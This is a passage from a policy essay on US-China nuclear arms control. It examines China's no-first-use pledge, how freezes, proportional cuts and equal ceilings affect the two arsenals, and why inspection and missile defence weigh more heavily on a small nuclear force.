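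They also disagree about where trust comes from. According to Gallagher, American officials in the 1990s expected confidence to grow out of successful cooperation on small practical matters. Chinese officials wanted the two countries to clarify their intentions and agree on general principles first, and expected practical cooperation to follow. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, once brought together experts from both countries to discuss this, and found that the Chinese experts cared less about how many weapons were where than about whether the United States saw China as a likely enemy or as a partner. To someone who thinks this way, an American refusal to promise no first use is a rather alarming sign of American intentions.

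Many Americans saw behavioural agreements as "arms control junk food", satisfying for a while but insubstantial, because behaviour can change much faster than an arsenal. They regarded no-first-use pledges as pure propaganda. The US government still prefers direct inspection, and in October 2026 the Trump administration was pressing China for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites (Atwood and Winkie, 2026, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*).

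Gallagher's account explains a good deal, including why China asks for promises that American officials consider worthless. However, each country's philosophy also suits its position. A country with a small arsenal, which secrecy helps to protect, benefits from a system that rewards declarations. Gallagher could also still point out in 2019 that China had not undertaken a major nuclear build-up in response to American advances. She says official explanations deserve more belief the more consistently words and actions match over time. By that standard, the growth of China's arsenal since then has made the Chinese explanation harder to accept but has not refuted it.

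### Whether anyone should believe the pledge

Inspectors cannot verify a no-first-use pledge. In *When Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, Talmadge, Narang and Michelini (2024) studied when a country's enemies believe such a pledge, by examining those made by the Soviet Union, China and India. They conclude that enemies believe a pledge only if relations are already fairly good or the country making it has no ability to strike first. Otherwise, even a latent ability to strike first leads enemies to assume that the country might do so. They find that the conditions for belief are rare.

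In the theory of costly signals, an action is evidence of sincerity only if an insincere government would be less likely to take it. Suppose an American planner puts the chance that China would use nuclear weapons first in a losing war at 30 percent. A government that intended to do so would make a no-first-use pledge as readily as one that did not, so the pledge should leave the estimate at 30 percent. Storing warheads away from missiles would slow down a first strike, so an insincere government is less likely to do it. If nine in ten sincere governments would store their warheads this way but only three in ten insincere ones would, then seeing the warheads in storage should lower the planner's estimate to 12.5 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why analysts pay more attention to how China stores its warheads than to what it pledges.

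By this measure China's behaviour has supported its words fairly well. If Kristensen and Korda are right that it stores the vast majority of its warheads apart from their missiles, it is badly prepared to launch a surprise attack. But this is an outside estimate, and China could mate warheads to missiles in a crisis. It would also have to do this to retaliate, so the other side might be unable to tell whether it was preparing to strike first or to strike back.

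China's modernisation may also weaken this evidence. The government says in the white paper that it is improving early warning and rapid response. A force with both could launch on warning, firing after sensors detect incoming missiles but before they land. Cunningham and Fravel found Chinese strategists debating whether this would be consistent with the pledge. A launch on warning arguably counts as retaliation because it answers an attack already under way. But if the warning were false, China would have started a nuclear war while believing that it was keeping its promise. Crews would also need to keep warheads on the missiles, which would remove the clearest outward sign that China did not plan to strike first.

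Analysts draw opposite conclusions from the build-up. Mount (2024), in *No First Use Can Still Help to Reduce US-China Nuclear Risks*, thinks it raises serious questions about what the pledge means and how long it will last. Defense Priorities (2022), an American think tank, thinks China is strengthening its second strike so that the United States cannot coerce it, especially over Taiwan, and sees no contradiction with the pledge. More missiles would be consistent with either view. Mount suggests that the two governments would gain more by changing their plans and forces to rely less on first use, and by discussing the subject, than by making declarations. This seems right, because they would have to give something up to make those changes but not to issue a declaration.

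When outsiders have little to observe, they study the wording of official statements. A 2013 Chinese defence white paper left the pledge out of its description of the missile force, though a similar passage in 2008 had included it. An analyst at the Carnegie Endowment found the omission hard to explain unless China was rethinking its policy. A few days later, China's ambassador told an NPT meeting that China "has adhered" to no first use, which the analyst thought left open whether the policy still applied. Chinese officials have since repeated the pledge many times, and the 2025 white paper states it without qualification, so any rethink in 2013 did not change the declared policy.

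The most serious ambiguity concerns conventional attacks on nuclear forces. In a war over Taiwan, the United States might bomb Chinese missile bases with ordinary explosives and destroy some nuclear missiles along with conventional ones. The pledge would still forbid China to use nuclear weapons, because nobody else had used them. But each day China waited, it might lose more of its ability to retaliate. In a separate article, Talmadge argues that Chinese leaders could reasonably fear an attempt to disarm them and see limited nuclear use as their least bad option, whatever they had promised.

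China benefits from leaving open whether a conventional attack on its nuclear forces would count as "first use." Cunningham and Fravel concluded that the debate among Chinese strategists over this question serves mainly to deter the United States from such an attack. If China said it would never respond with nuclear weapons, it might invite an attack, and if it said it would, it would give up a pledge that is supposed to hold under any circumstances.

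At a press briefing in July 2005, Zhu Chenghu, a Chinese general and dean at China's National Defense University, reportedly said that if American missiles and guided weapons hit Chinese territory, China would have to respond with nuclear weapons. He added that the no-first-use pledge could change and that it had only applied to non-nuclear countries. The second remark contradicts the wording of China's 1964 statement. Lieggi's *Going Beyond the Stir*, a report published by the American nuclear security organisation NTI, records that a journalist who was present did not believe the remarks were an accidental outburst. But a dean at a military university does not set nuclear policy, and the government has continued to repeat the pledge.

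### Sha Zukang's proposal

Sha Zukang made a more considered challenge to the pledge. As disarmament ambassador, he had forwarded the government's *China's National Statement on Security Assurances* (1995), which begins with the no-first-use pledge, to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, and he had led China's negotiations on the treaty banning all nuclear tests. On 15 September 2021, long retired, he told a meeting in Beijing that China should review the pledge and consider "minor adjustments". He proposed that the unconditional promise no longer apply to the United States unless the two countries agreed on mutual no first use or the United States stopped undermining China's strategic security. Pekingnology's *Senior ex-diplomat suggests fine-tuning China's nuclear weapons policy* published the speech with Sha's own English translation.

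The change would not have been minor, since the pledge matters most against the United States. The South China Morning Post reported in *China should fine-tune nuclear weapons policy amid US pressure* that Sha was speaking to more than 200 arms control experts. At the end, he said he had spoken "under instructions" and asked his listeners to ignore anything he had got wrong. It is hard to know what to make of this. Liu reports in *China backs 'no first use' nuclear policy* that the following month the foreign ministry issued a position paper that highlighted China's record on no first use and called on nuclear states to give up pre-emptive deterrence. That looks like a rejection of Sha's idea, but the paper covered China's work at the United Nations in general, and the ministry did not have to respond to him in it.

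Sha's proposal conflicts with the official reasoning for the pledge. In the 2024 working paper, the foreign ministry based the policy on the idea that nobody can win a nuclear war, which would be true however the United States behaved. Sha treated the pledge as a concession to China's main rival, for which China got nothing and could reasonably demand something in return. He did not oppose arms control, since in the same speech he proposed declaring that China would eventually join nuclear disarmament and accept verification, depending on American cuts. If officials share his view privately, the pledge depends more on relations with Washington than they admit.

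### American objections to a mutual pledge

The United States keeps the option of using nuclear weapons first, though Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, notes that it reserves this for extreme circumstances threatening its vital interests or those of its allies. These allies are the main difficulty with a no-first-use pledge. Japan, for example, has no nuclear weapons and relies on the United States to deter attacks, including large conventional ones. Dodge and Payne (2024), in *No First Use Threatening Alliance Cohesion, Assurance and Non-Proliferation*, argue that a no-first-use policy would make this protection less believable, and that worried allies might then build their own nuclear weapons. They say that replacing the nuclear threat with something equally reassuring would take enormous resources.

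Alberque adds that a country with stronger conventional forces might attack more readily if it no longer feared a nuclear reply, and he has Taiwan in mind as China's target. He also objects that China's draft leaves out the nuclear-armed countries outside the NPT, such as India and Pakistan, and he considers the whole initiative a distraction. China announced its pledge on the day of its first nuclear test, circulated its draft treaty in 1994 while refusing to join a moratorium on testing, and published the 2024 text in the middle of its build-up.

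The charge of distraction is the weakest of these objections, at least where it relies on timing. A country can hardly promise not to use a weapon first before it has one, and China also called for the pledge in 1971 and 1982. The objection about allies is much stronger. American policy has also moved further from what China wants. Perry World House reports that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, wants to focus on limited nuclear options that could help the United States control escalation in a great-power war.

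Chinese officials reply that the alliances are part of the problem. In the white paper, the government says China has never provided a "nuclear umbrella" for another country or stationed nuclear weapons abroad. Li told the United Nations that countries under such umbrellas claim to support disarmament while increasingly relying on nuclear weapons. In its April 2026 paper, the foreign ministry asked nuclear powers to abolish these arrangements as soon as possible. It has also pointed to support for no first use from the UN secretary-general and from groups of states in South-East Asia and Africa. Zhao (2021), in *China and the International Debate on No First Use of Nuclear Weapons*, describes China as the only nuclear-armed country with an unconditional pledge, so its diplomats can at least say they are asking others only for what China has already promised.

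These replies do not solve the American problem. China is asking the United States to abandon the threat on which its allies rely, and the suggestion that it abandon its guarantees to them as well asks it to give up even more. If enemies rarely believe such pledges, as Talmadge and her co-authors argue, an American one would probably not persuade Chinese planners that their missiles were safe unless American forces changed too. The pledge might still matter to Chinese leaders as a sign of how Washington regarded them, which is roughly what Gallagher's account would predict.

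The same promise would also require China to give up fairly little and the United States a great deal. Gallagher and Alberque, who agree on little else, both say China long expected to survive a conventional invasion without using nuclear weapons, which Alberque attributes to its size, location and population. China also has no allies under a nuclear umbrella to reassure. American officials can fairly complain that a rule worded identically for everyone would constrain mostly them, and Chinese officials make the same complaint about numerical limits.

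## Why freezes and equal cuts favour the larger arsenal

China's distrust of identical rules goes back to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which limited testing but not the size of arsenals. The treaty placed little burden on the three countries that wrote it, but following it would have stopped China's programme or at least delayed it by years.

The United States carried out more than half of its nuclear tests underground after signing the treaty. Wu, in *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition*, finds that the treaty did not substantively restrict either superpower's weapons development. The Chinese Government (1964) similarly complained that the three powers wanted to "tie up the hands and feet of all peace-loving countries".

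Washington and Moscow had other motives too. Wu notes that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had left both afraid of nuclear war. But even if the rule was sincere, its burden would have fallen almost entirely on China.

### The weaker party's tradition

Wu (2025), in *Keeping Pace with the Times*, uses this kind of experience to explain Chinese arms control policy in general. He objects that many scholars assume a theory drawn from American and Soviet history applies everywhere. He argues that China developed its own arms control tradition because it has been the weaker party in an unequal nuclear relationship. In his account, Chinese officials use arms control policy to protect military modernisation, put building military capabilities ahead of reassuring rivals and reducing risks, and maintain a high level of secrecy.

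Put simply, the lesson of 1963 was to protect modernisation. A country that started late has more unfinished work than its rivals, so almost any limit will interrupt its programme more than theirs. Reassurance is a low priority for a different reason. Hotlines suited two superpowers that feared a surprise attack, but China's leaders had more reason to worry about threats their country could not answer, and hotlines do nothing about those.

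Wu compares numbers of nuclear tests to show what the weaker party loses. By his count, the United States had carried out 1,050 and China 45 when they signed the 1996 treaty banning all tests. In his view, the treaty froze this gap and held China's weapons at a low technical level, particularly in reliability and the design of new warheads. The US Department of Energy lists 1,054 American tests, including 24 conducted jointly with Britain. The Hoover Institution uses 1,030, the total without the joint tests. The ratio is about 23 to 1 on any of these counts.

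The ratio exaggerates the difference in knowledge, because weapons designers learn less from their thousandth test than from their tenth. This also means that China gives up more than the United States does when both stop testing. Similarly, according to the Hoover Institution's discussion of very small nuclear tests, such tests would be of limited value for maintaining the American stockpile but could be of some benefit to China.

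According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China Has the Most to Gain from New Nuclear Tests*, China stopped testing later than the United States and Russia because its designers needed more time to perfect a smaller, lighter warhead. Their existing warheads were too big for the road-mobile intercontinental missile that became the backbone of the force. So China finished the work it most needed and then accepted the test ban, which is roughly what it had accused the superpowers of doing in 1963. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs now cites its low number of tests as a sign of restraint, while Wu treats the same number as a handicap.

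Other evidence supports Wu's description of the tradition. Sha Zukang said in his 2021 speech that arms control diplomacy must protect China's legitimate interests in "strategic security and arms development", in Pekingnology's translation. In *China's Atomic Pessimism and the Future of Arms Control*, Hiim and Trøan (2021) followed a decade of Chinese expert writing on the subject and found that many strategists saw American proposals as a trap to lock in American superiority. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* called arms control a "struggle" in which great powers try to protect their advantages. Hiim and Trøan think this view is too cynical but partly warranted, because American officials had offered few specific proposals that would serve China's interests.

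The three features may not all follow from weakness. In the earlier *Trilateral arms control initiative*, Wu (2019) attributed China's lack of openness to its political and cultural traditions rather than its security needs, and thought that China could reveal much more without endangering itself. If he was right, some of the secrecy is habit. Chinese officials also apply the argument from inequality very widely. Clarke (2025) quotes the government's recent white paper's claim that, because nuclear-weapon states differ so much, "there are no measures to reduce nuclear risks that can be universally applied". That is hard to accept, because giving warning of a missile test, for example, does not become more dangerous to the sender when the recipient has more warheads.

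### China's terms in 1982 and 2020

China has at times stated its conditions for joining negotiations. In June 1982, at a special session of the United Nations General Assembly on disarmament, Foreign Minister Huang Hua proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union first stop testing, improving and making nuclear weapons and cut their existing weapons by half. China and the other nuclear powers would then join in.

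This plan combined a freeze with a proportional cut, the two kinds of limit that China resists for itself, and applied both only to the superpowers. If they had accepted, their arsenals would have kept the same position relative to each other while moving closer to China's in size. The plan shows that Chinese officials objected to coming under freezes and proportional cuts while China's arsenal was so much smaller, not to such limits in principle.

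Both superpowers later cut their arsenals by well over the plan's 50 percent, but China did not join. Public estimates put the American stockpile at more than 20,000 warheads in the early 1980s and the Soviet stockpile higher still, compared with about 3,700 usable warheads for the United States and 4,400 for Russia now. Chinese officials can fairly answer that the plan also required the superpowers to stop improving and making weapons, and both have continued to modernise. But halving was the plan's only numerical requirement, and after the superpowers met it, Chinese officials asked for "drastic" or "deep and substantive" cuts and no longer said how deep.

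Fu Cong, then head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, gave a more definite answer in July 2020, when the first Trump administration was pressing China to join three-way talks. He said China would be happy to join the next day if the United States was ready to come down to China's level, but added that he knew this would not happen. Wu cites an academic estimate of 350 Chinese warheads that year. The United States had about 3,800, so it would have had to give up roughly 90 percent of its stockpile to match China, a far larger cut than Huang had asked for.

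Fu expected the United States to say no, so his condition amounted to a refusal. But he had no American plan to respond to. Wu says the Trump administration never proposed a substantive one and calls its methods simple and crude.

Clarke suggests that China may consider arms control with the United States only after it has reached at least parity. He infers this from the tradition Wu describes, the white paper and China's arsenal growth. Fu's condition would also produce equal numbers, but through cuts by the United States. The growth of China's arsenal has made that condition a little easier to meet, since the United States would now have to cut its own by about 83 percent to match China's 620 warheads.

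### Three limits applied to the same two arsenals

The table applies each kind of numerical limit to SIPRI's estimates of total warheads, including retired ones, for January 2026.

| Limit | China | United States | American warheads for each Chinese one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, January 2026 | 620 | 5,042 | 8.1 |
| Freeze | 620 | 5,042 | 8.1 |
| Both cut by half | 310 | 2,521 | 8.1 |
| Equal ceiling of 1,000 | 620, with room for 380 more | 1,000 | 1.6, falling to 1 if China builds up to the ceiling |
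| Equal ceiling of 300 | 300 | 300 | 1 |

A freeze requires no one to destroy anything, but it makes the present American-to-Chinese warhead ratio of about 8 to 1 permanent. Halving both arsenals would keep that ratio and leave China with roughly the arsenal it had in 2019, even though the United States would give up 2,521 warheads and China only 310. An equal ceiling anywhere between China's current 620 warheads and the United States' 5,042 would force cuts on the United States alone and let China build more, even under a disarmament treaty.

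Halving both arsenals could even increase the ratio of American to Chinese usable warheads. If a treaty counted total warheads, the United States could meet its obligation by scrapping its 1,342 retired warheads and 1,179 usable ones. Its usable stockpile would fall 32 percent, from 3,700 to 2,521. China has few or no retired warheads, so it would lose half of its usable force, and the ratio would rise from 6 to 1 to about 8 to 1.

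Which side a limit favours therefore depends on what the parties agree to count. If they froze launchers for intercontinental missiles, China would keep its lead over both the United States and Russia. If they froze deployed warheads, China would have about 34 and the United States 1,770. The United States and the Soviet Union argued for decades about what to count. In 1974 they agreed in outline to a ceiling of 2,400 missiles and bombers each. Paul Nitze, a former American negotiator, objected that the Soviet SS-18 missile could lift seven times as much as the American Minuteman III, so equal numbers would leave the Soviet Union well ahead.

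American negotiators have also made China's complaint about proportional cuts. At the Reykjavik summit of 1986, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed cutting all strategic weapons by half. According to Wu's study of the superpower talks, the American side welcomed the offer but noted that the Soviet Union would still have more warheads afterwards. The two governments settled on equal ceilings of 6,000 warheads and 1,600 delivery vehicles. A few years earlier, each government had preferred the formula that took more from the other. The Soviet Union had proposed that each side cut its delivery vehicles by 20 percent. The Reagan administration had replied with a common limit of 5,000 ballistic missile warheads and tight restrictions on large land-based missiles, which would have required substantial Soviet cuts while American modernisation continued.

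This makes the Chinese objection look fairly ordinary. But the superpowers were close enough in strength for both to tolerate a common ceiling. A ceiling of 1,000 warheads would require the United States to eliminate four-fifths of its arsenal while China eliminated nothing. American planners also have reason to see an equal ceiling as unequal, because they have to consider Russia as well. If all three countries had 1,000 warheads, the United States would face 2,000 held by two potential enemies, and Wu reports that specialists in Washington are already debating whether deterring both at once requires a larger arsenal.

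### When it pays to refuse a freeze

A ratio of 8 to 1 looks bad for China, but it might be better than the ratio China would face without an agreement. Suppose the stronger country has A warheads and its arsenal grows at a rate a each year, while the weaker country has C warheads and grows at a rate c. Without a freeze, the ratio after t years will be

(A ÷ C) × ((1 + a) ÷ (1 + c))^t

A freeze keeps the ratio of the stronger country's arsenal (A) to the weaker country's (C) at A ÷ C. If the weaker country's arsenal is growing faster in percentage terms, the ratio would have fallen, so a freeze takes away an improvement that country could have expected. If the stronger country's arsenal is growing faster, a freeze protects the weaker country from falling further behind.

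China's arsenal grew from about 260 warheads in 2015 to about 600 in 2025, roughly 9 percent a year, while the American stockpile hardly changed. Wu's 2019 article gives about 290 warheads for China and 3,800 for the United States, a ratio of 13 to 1. That year the Trump administration began asking for three-way arms control. China declined, and by January 2026 it had 620 warheads against 3,700 usable American ones, a ratio of 6 to 1. A freeze in 2019 would have held China at less than half its present force, so by this measure China benefited greatly from refusing.

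Growth averaged 9 percent a year, but the rate varied widely. On these estimates, it was about 3 percent a year from 2015 to 2019, then about 13 percent until 2025, and about 3 percent again in 2025. Some of this variation may reflect when outside analysts detected the growth rather than when it happened. If the Pentagon is right that China will have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, growth will have to return to at least 10 percent a year, and China will still gain by waiting. If the slower pace of 2025 continues, China would give up much less by accepting a freeze. Parity is far off in either case. Even at 9 percent a year, and with the usable American stockpile constant at 3,700, China would not catch up until about 2047.

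A freeze can also favour the country with fewer missiles, if only its rival is still building. Before SALT I, the 1972 American-Soviet agreement on missile numbers, the Soviet Union had more offensive missiles than the United States and was adding about 200 a year, while the United States had no plans to add any. SALT I allowed the Soviet Union 2,347 land-based and submarine-launched missiles and the United States only 1,710. Henry Jackson, an influential Democratic senator, was furious, and he got the Senate to demand equal numbers in later treaties. But without the agreement, the Soviet Union would have added another thousand missiles in five years at the rate it was building.

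In Wu's account, the Soviet Union accepted limits on its missiles because it got limits on American missile defence in return, which Congress had not been planning to fund on a large scale anyway. A country that is expanding its arsenal quickly has little reason to accept a freeze for its own sake, but it may accept one in exchange for something else. China is now in something like the Soviet position, though with a smaller arsenal, and the United States would have to decide what it was prepared to offer.

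American officials have tried threats instead. In 2020 Marshall Billingslea, Trump's arms control envoy, said the United States knew how to win arms races and could "spend the adversary into oblivion". In terms of the formula, he was telling China that a would soon be larger than c. If true, that would have been a good reason to accept a freeze. Chinese leaders had little cause to believe him, and six years later the American stockpile was slightly smaller. Wu thinks such pressure also confirms the Chinese belief that arms control is a political weapon.

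However, the two growth rates are linked. Some in Washington already cite China's new silos as a reason to deploy more warheads. The United States has about 1,900 usable warheads that are not deployed, three times China's arsenal, and it could put many of them on existing missiles and bombers without making new ones. At 9 percent a year, China would add about 56 warheads in the coming year. Its growth could provoke an American deployment that it could not match for decades. China's refusal has worked in its favour since 2019, but it could quite suddenly start to harm China, particularly now that New START no longer limits American deployments.

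The test ban of 1963 is an extreme case of the same calculation. China had not yet tested a weapon, so a permanent halt would have left it without a proven one. Its leaders plainly saw refusing as in China's interest. A freeze at 620 warheads would be much milder, because it would leave China with a larger arsenal than its officials called sufficient ten years ago. Chinese strategists who cite 1963 against every later limit argue as if China still had no deterrent.

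### Surviving warheads and ratios

A country that wants only to retaliate cares how many of its warheads would survive a first strike and reach their targets, not how the size of its arsenal compares with its rival's. Chinese officials take this position when they say they do not seek parity, so they cannot consistently object to a freeze merely because it preserves an 8 to 1 disadvantage.

China can object on grounds of status. In its 1964 statement, it complained about the haughtiness of countries that had the bomb, and a treaty that permanently limited China to an eighth of America's warheads would be humiliating to sign. But Chinese officials do not usually present their nuclear requirements as a matter of prestige.

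Proportional cuts are a more serious military problem for China. If again a tenth of its force survived an attack, four-fifths of the survivors worked and there were no defences, about 50 of its 620 warheads would reach their targets. If both countries halved their arsenals, China would have 310 warheads, of which only about 25 would get through. The United States would still have 2,521, far more than it would need to devastate China in retaliation for any attack.

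China would gain little safety from a cut in American warheads if it had to cut its own forces in the same proportion. Wu cites reports that China is building 320 missile silos. An attacker that assigned two warheads to each would need 640, or 36 percent of the warheads the United States now has deployed. If both the silos and the deployed warheads were halved, it would need 320 out of 885, which is still 36 percent. If the United States alone came down to 620 deployed warheads, it could not assign two to every silo even by using all of them. The old Chinese demand that the superpowers cut first therefore has a military purpose as well as a moral one, at least for missiles in fixed silos. The survival of mobile missiles depends more on the enemy failing to find them.

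Whether China could halve its arsenal and still have an adequate deterrent depends on what share of its warheads would survive a first strike. Among the Chinese experts whom Cunningham and Fravel interviewed, the most demanding wanted at least ten missiles to get through American defences. If a tenth of the force survives, the 310 warheads left after the cut would comfortably meet that standard, as long as the defences are weak. If only 2 percent survives, about 10 warheads would get through now and 5 after the cut.

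A freeze is easier to reconcile with a retaliatory strategy if the survival rate holds. If it stayed at 10 percent, China would still be able to land 50 warheads in retaliation indefinitely. But a freeze on warheads would not stop the United States from reducing that number with better surveillance. On this reading, China's complaint is strongest when it focuses on what the stronger side may still do after everyone has stopped adding warheads, rather than on fairness.

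A high equal ceiling should suit such a strategy best. Hiim and Trøan thought in 2021 that China was unlikely to trade a cap on its arsenal for American cuts unless the cap was set very high. Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, had already suggested something close to this in April 2019, when he told a Senate committee that the administration wanted to bring China into New START, which allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. China had almost none under the treaty's counting rules, because it stored its warheads away from their missiles. Gregory Kulacki, an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, remarked that Pompeo's idea would allow deep American cuts "or large Chinese increases". Rust (2025), in *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?*, doubts that China will ever have 1,550 warheads in total, let alone deploy that many.

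China's foreign ministry nevertheless said China would not join any negotiations on a three-way disarmament agreement. Pompeo had made no formal offer, and a real one might have set a much lower limit for China. But New START's ceiling would have left China free to build for decades, so the fear of permanent inferiority cannot explain its lack of interest. New START also required its members to exchange data on their forces and admit foreign inspectors to their missile bases.

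## Why inspection and missile defence matter more to a small force

Under New START, Russia and the United States could each inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. They also exchanged lists of their missiles and bombers and their locations every six months, and notified each other when the details changed. Both could accept this because an attacker with a complete list of either country's bases would still have faced devastating retaliation. China has far fewer warheads to spare, so its officials could object to inspection even if they thought a treaty's numbers were fair. They could object for a similar reason to a treaty that left missile defence unrestricted.

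### What inspectors could give away

Inspection could lower s, the term in the retaliation formula for the share of warheads that survives a first strike. Suppose a country has 200 warheads and, as before, four-fifths of the surviving warheads work. If inspectors' findings help an enemy locate more of the force, and the share that survives falls from a fifth to a tenth, the country would land 16 warheads instead of 32. A country with 2,000 warheads would also lose half its retaliation, but it would still land 160.

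When a force is very small, even a published total can help an attacker. If American intelligence had located 18 Chinese missiles and China had declared 18, an American president would know that a successful attack on them would leave none. China's old "quantitative ambiguity" prevented that certainty. The ambiguity matters less now, because an attacker facing several hundred warheads, many of them on mobile launchers, could hardly be sure of having found them all even if China published the total.

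Knowing which silos are loaded would be more useful to an attacker today. *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026) reports an American intelligence claim that a third of the silos at China's new missile bases hold intercontinental missiles. If China has 320 silos, about 107 are loaded. An attacker who cannot tell which ones must aim at all of them, which takes 640 warheads at two per silo. With an up-to-date list, the attacker would need only 214 and could use the other 426 on other targets. American intelligence may already know which silos are loaded, but it has not said so publicly.

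Inspection is less dangerous for mobile missiles, because they can be moved after the inspector leaves. Russia keeps many of its missiles on road-mobile launchers, and it accepted inspectors for years. However, mobile missiles are safe only once they have left their bases. China keeps its forces on low alert, so an enemy that knew where the launchers were garaged might destroy many of them in a surprise attack. Repeated visits could also show foreign officers how quickly crews can disperse.

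Identical inspection rights could expose more of the Chinese force that would survive a first strike than of the American one. Many American warheads are on submarines at sea, where inspectors do not follow them. China has missile submarines too, but the Chinese technical expert writing for Brookings says the United States has become better at detecting them in the South China Sea and the Pacific, and is trying to track mobile land-based missiles from space. According to an article in The Strategist, published by an Australian research institute, China is unlikely to accept detailed inspection with such a weak arsenal, because weaker parties usually rely more on deception.

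### The defence of ambiguity and its costs

Fu Cong, who set out China's terms for three-way talks in 2020, also made the official case for secrecy that year. He told a Russian newspaper that China had to keep "a certain degree of ambiguity" about its numbers for its nuclear strategy to work, especially while the United States had a huge arsenal and hostile policies (Lo, *American hostility means China can't come clean on its nuclear arsenal*). In its April 2026 report to the NPT conference, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs claimed to practise "maximum nuclear transparency without compromising national security". The exception for national security lets the ministry withhold almost anything. China's 2025 arms control white paper disappointed many readers who wanted more detail about the arsenal, but Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, thinks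 such openness was never likely.

Secrecy can weaken the protection it gives China, because foreign planners who cannot see an arsenal may prepare for the largest one they can imagine. In 2011 a group at Georgetown University led by Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon official, suggested that China might have as many as 3,000 warheads hidden in tunnels, more than ten times the usual estimate. Planners who believe such a figure will want more warheads, sensors and interceptors, which reduce the number of Chinese warheads that would reach their targets.

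But official warnings have not always been too high. In May 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that China might double its arsenal from roughly 300 warheads to 600 within a decade. The Strategist called this possible but noted that the agency's earlier estimates had tended to be too high. By SIPRI's estimate, China reached 600 in less than six years. American officials who distrust Chinese assurances can now point out that secrecy hid how quickly China would build.

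Satellites have also exposed much of what inspectors would see. In 2021 American researchers studying commercial satellite photographs found two fields of more than a hundred silos each, near Yumen and Hami in western China. A treaty that counted silos would have given the American government little information that private researchers had not already published. In 2019 Richard Weitz of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argued on the website China-US Focus that China should publish how many warheads and delivery systems it has. His case is stronger now that the arsenal has grown, because China depends less on hiding the total.

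Some kinds of openness would do China almost no harm. A notice of a missile test gives a time and a stretch of sea, which does not help anyone find a launcher in wartime. China has also shown new missiles at military parades, including a new type of DF-31 in September 2025. A country trying to deter an attack wants its enemy to know that such missiles exist.

Inspectors could also visit factories instead of missile bases. In *Discussion of China's Nuclear Transparency Options*, Zhang considers what inspections China could accept at its production sites under a treaty ending the manufacture of fissile material for weapons. These inspections would help limit how many warheads China could eventually build, but would reveal very little about where it keeps its missiles.

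Visits of this kind have some precedent. The expert writing for Brookings recalls that in the early 1990s China showed American nuclear scientists around its weapons laboratory and its test site. The United States had indicated it would receive Chinese scientists at its Nevada test site, but then refused. Exchanges between the two countries' weapons laboratories began in the mid-1990s and ended after the Cox Report of 1999, in which a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. The expert mostly blames American politics for these failures, and American officials would no doubt stress the alleged theft. Still, Chinese officials let foreigners into very sensitive places when this did not endanger the missiles they would need for a second strike.

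Their objection is therefore reasonable for the locations of mobile missiles and the contents of individual silos, but much weaker for test notices and production plants. Publishing the total might have been dangerous in 1995 but would be much less dangerous now.

### Interceptors and a small retaliation

Missile defence raises D in the formula, the number of warheads the enemy stops. D is an absolute number, so interceptors that can stop 11 warheads weaken a retaliation of 16 far more than one of 160.

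The present American system could plausibly engage eleven incoming warheads. By the end of 2017 the United States had 44 long-range interceptors, in Alaska and California. Outside analysts often assume that it would fire four at each warhead to make up for misses, although the real firing plan is secret. If each interceptor had an even chance of hitting and the misses were independent, four would stop a warhead about 94 percent of the time. But a decoy that fools one interceptor would probably fool the other three, so the real chance could be much lower.

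The table shows how inspection and missile defence would affect a small force and one ten times larger, assuming four-fifths of the surviving warheads work.

| Warheads before the attack | Land if a fifth survive | Land if a tenth survive | Land if a tenth survive and interceptors stop 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 32 | 16 | 5 |
| 2,000 | 320 | 160 | 149 |

The missile defence reduces the small country's retaliation by 69 percent and the large country's by 7 percent. It also makes inspection more dangerous. Without interceptors, a fall in the survival rate from a fifth to a tenth halves the small country's retaliation. With interceptors, the same fall cuts it from 21 warheads to 5, or by about three-quarters.

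To land 16 warheads despite the defence, the small country would need 338 before the attack instead of 200. If only a tenth survive the attack, it needs 12.5 more warheads for each one the defence can stop, or about three for every interceptor. Hiding its warheads better would also work, and decoys might be cheaper than either.

According to the expert writing for Brookings, missile defence has alarmed China since the 1980s, when Ronald Reagan planned to put weapons in space. Since the late 1990s Chinese experts have also worried about interceptors on land and at sea. The expert says the United States has never given a substantial answer, only that the system is defensive and not directed at China. Even if this is true, it does not solve China's problem, because interceptors that can stop ten North Korean warheads could also be used against ten Chinese ones.

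In a 2012 article that Cunningham and Fravel discuss, scholars linked to the missile force's command college wrote that an American campaign against missiles would include attacks on missile bases as well as interception. They expected that fewer missiles would survive and more warheads would be stopped. Other Chinese experts told Cunningham and Fravel that missile defences could start an arms race even if they did not work, as long as governments believed they might.

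At its present size, the American missile defence system is a limited threat to China. If a tenth of China's force survived, it could land about 50 warheads, and 11 interceptions would still leave 39. China's bigger difficulty is that it cannot know how many interceptions it will face later. Suppose it accepted a treaty that froze its force at 620 warheads but did not mention defences. At four interceptors per warhead, the United States could build the 200 or so needed to stop all 50 without breaking the treaty. China could not legally respond with more warheads, although it could still add decoys or hide its missiles better.

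The objection about missile defence is stronger than the one about inspection, because careful drafting can keep inspectors away from mobile missiles, but no procedure can make up for unlimited missile defences. It also suggests a bargain in which China limits its warheads if the United States limits its interceptors. The United States and the Soviet Union once made a roughly similar bargain.

### What China gained from the 1972 treaty

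In 1972, along with SALT I, the two superpowers signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which each promised not to build a nationwide defence against long-range missiles. Each could defend two sites with up to 100 interceptors at each, and in 1974 they reduced the limit to one site. They wanted these limits because a government that trusted its defences might be more willing to strike first, and because its rival would probably build more missiles to get through them.

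China did not sign the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty but had much to gain from it. In 1967 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, had announced a light nationwide missile defence and justified it mainly as protection against China, which did not yet have a missile that could reach the United States. The treaty banned such a system. The United States finished its one permitted site, in North Dakota, in 1975 and shut it within months. When China's first DF-5s entered service in the early 1980s, the United States had no interceptors that could stop them.

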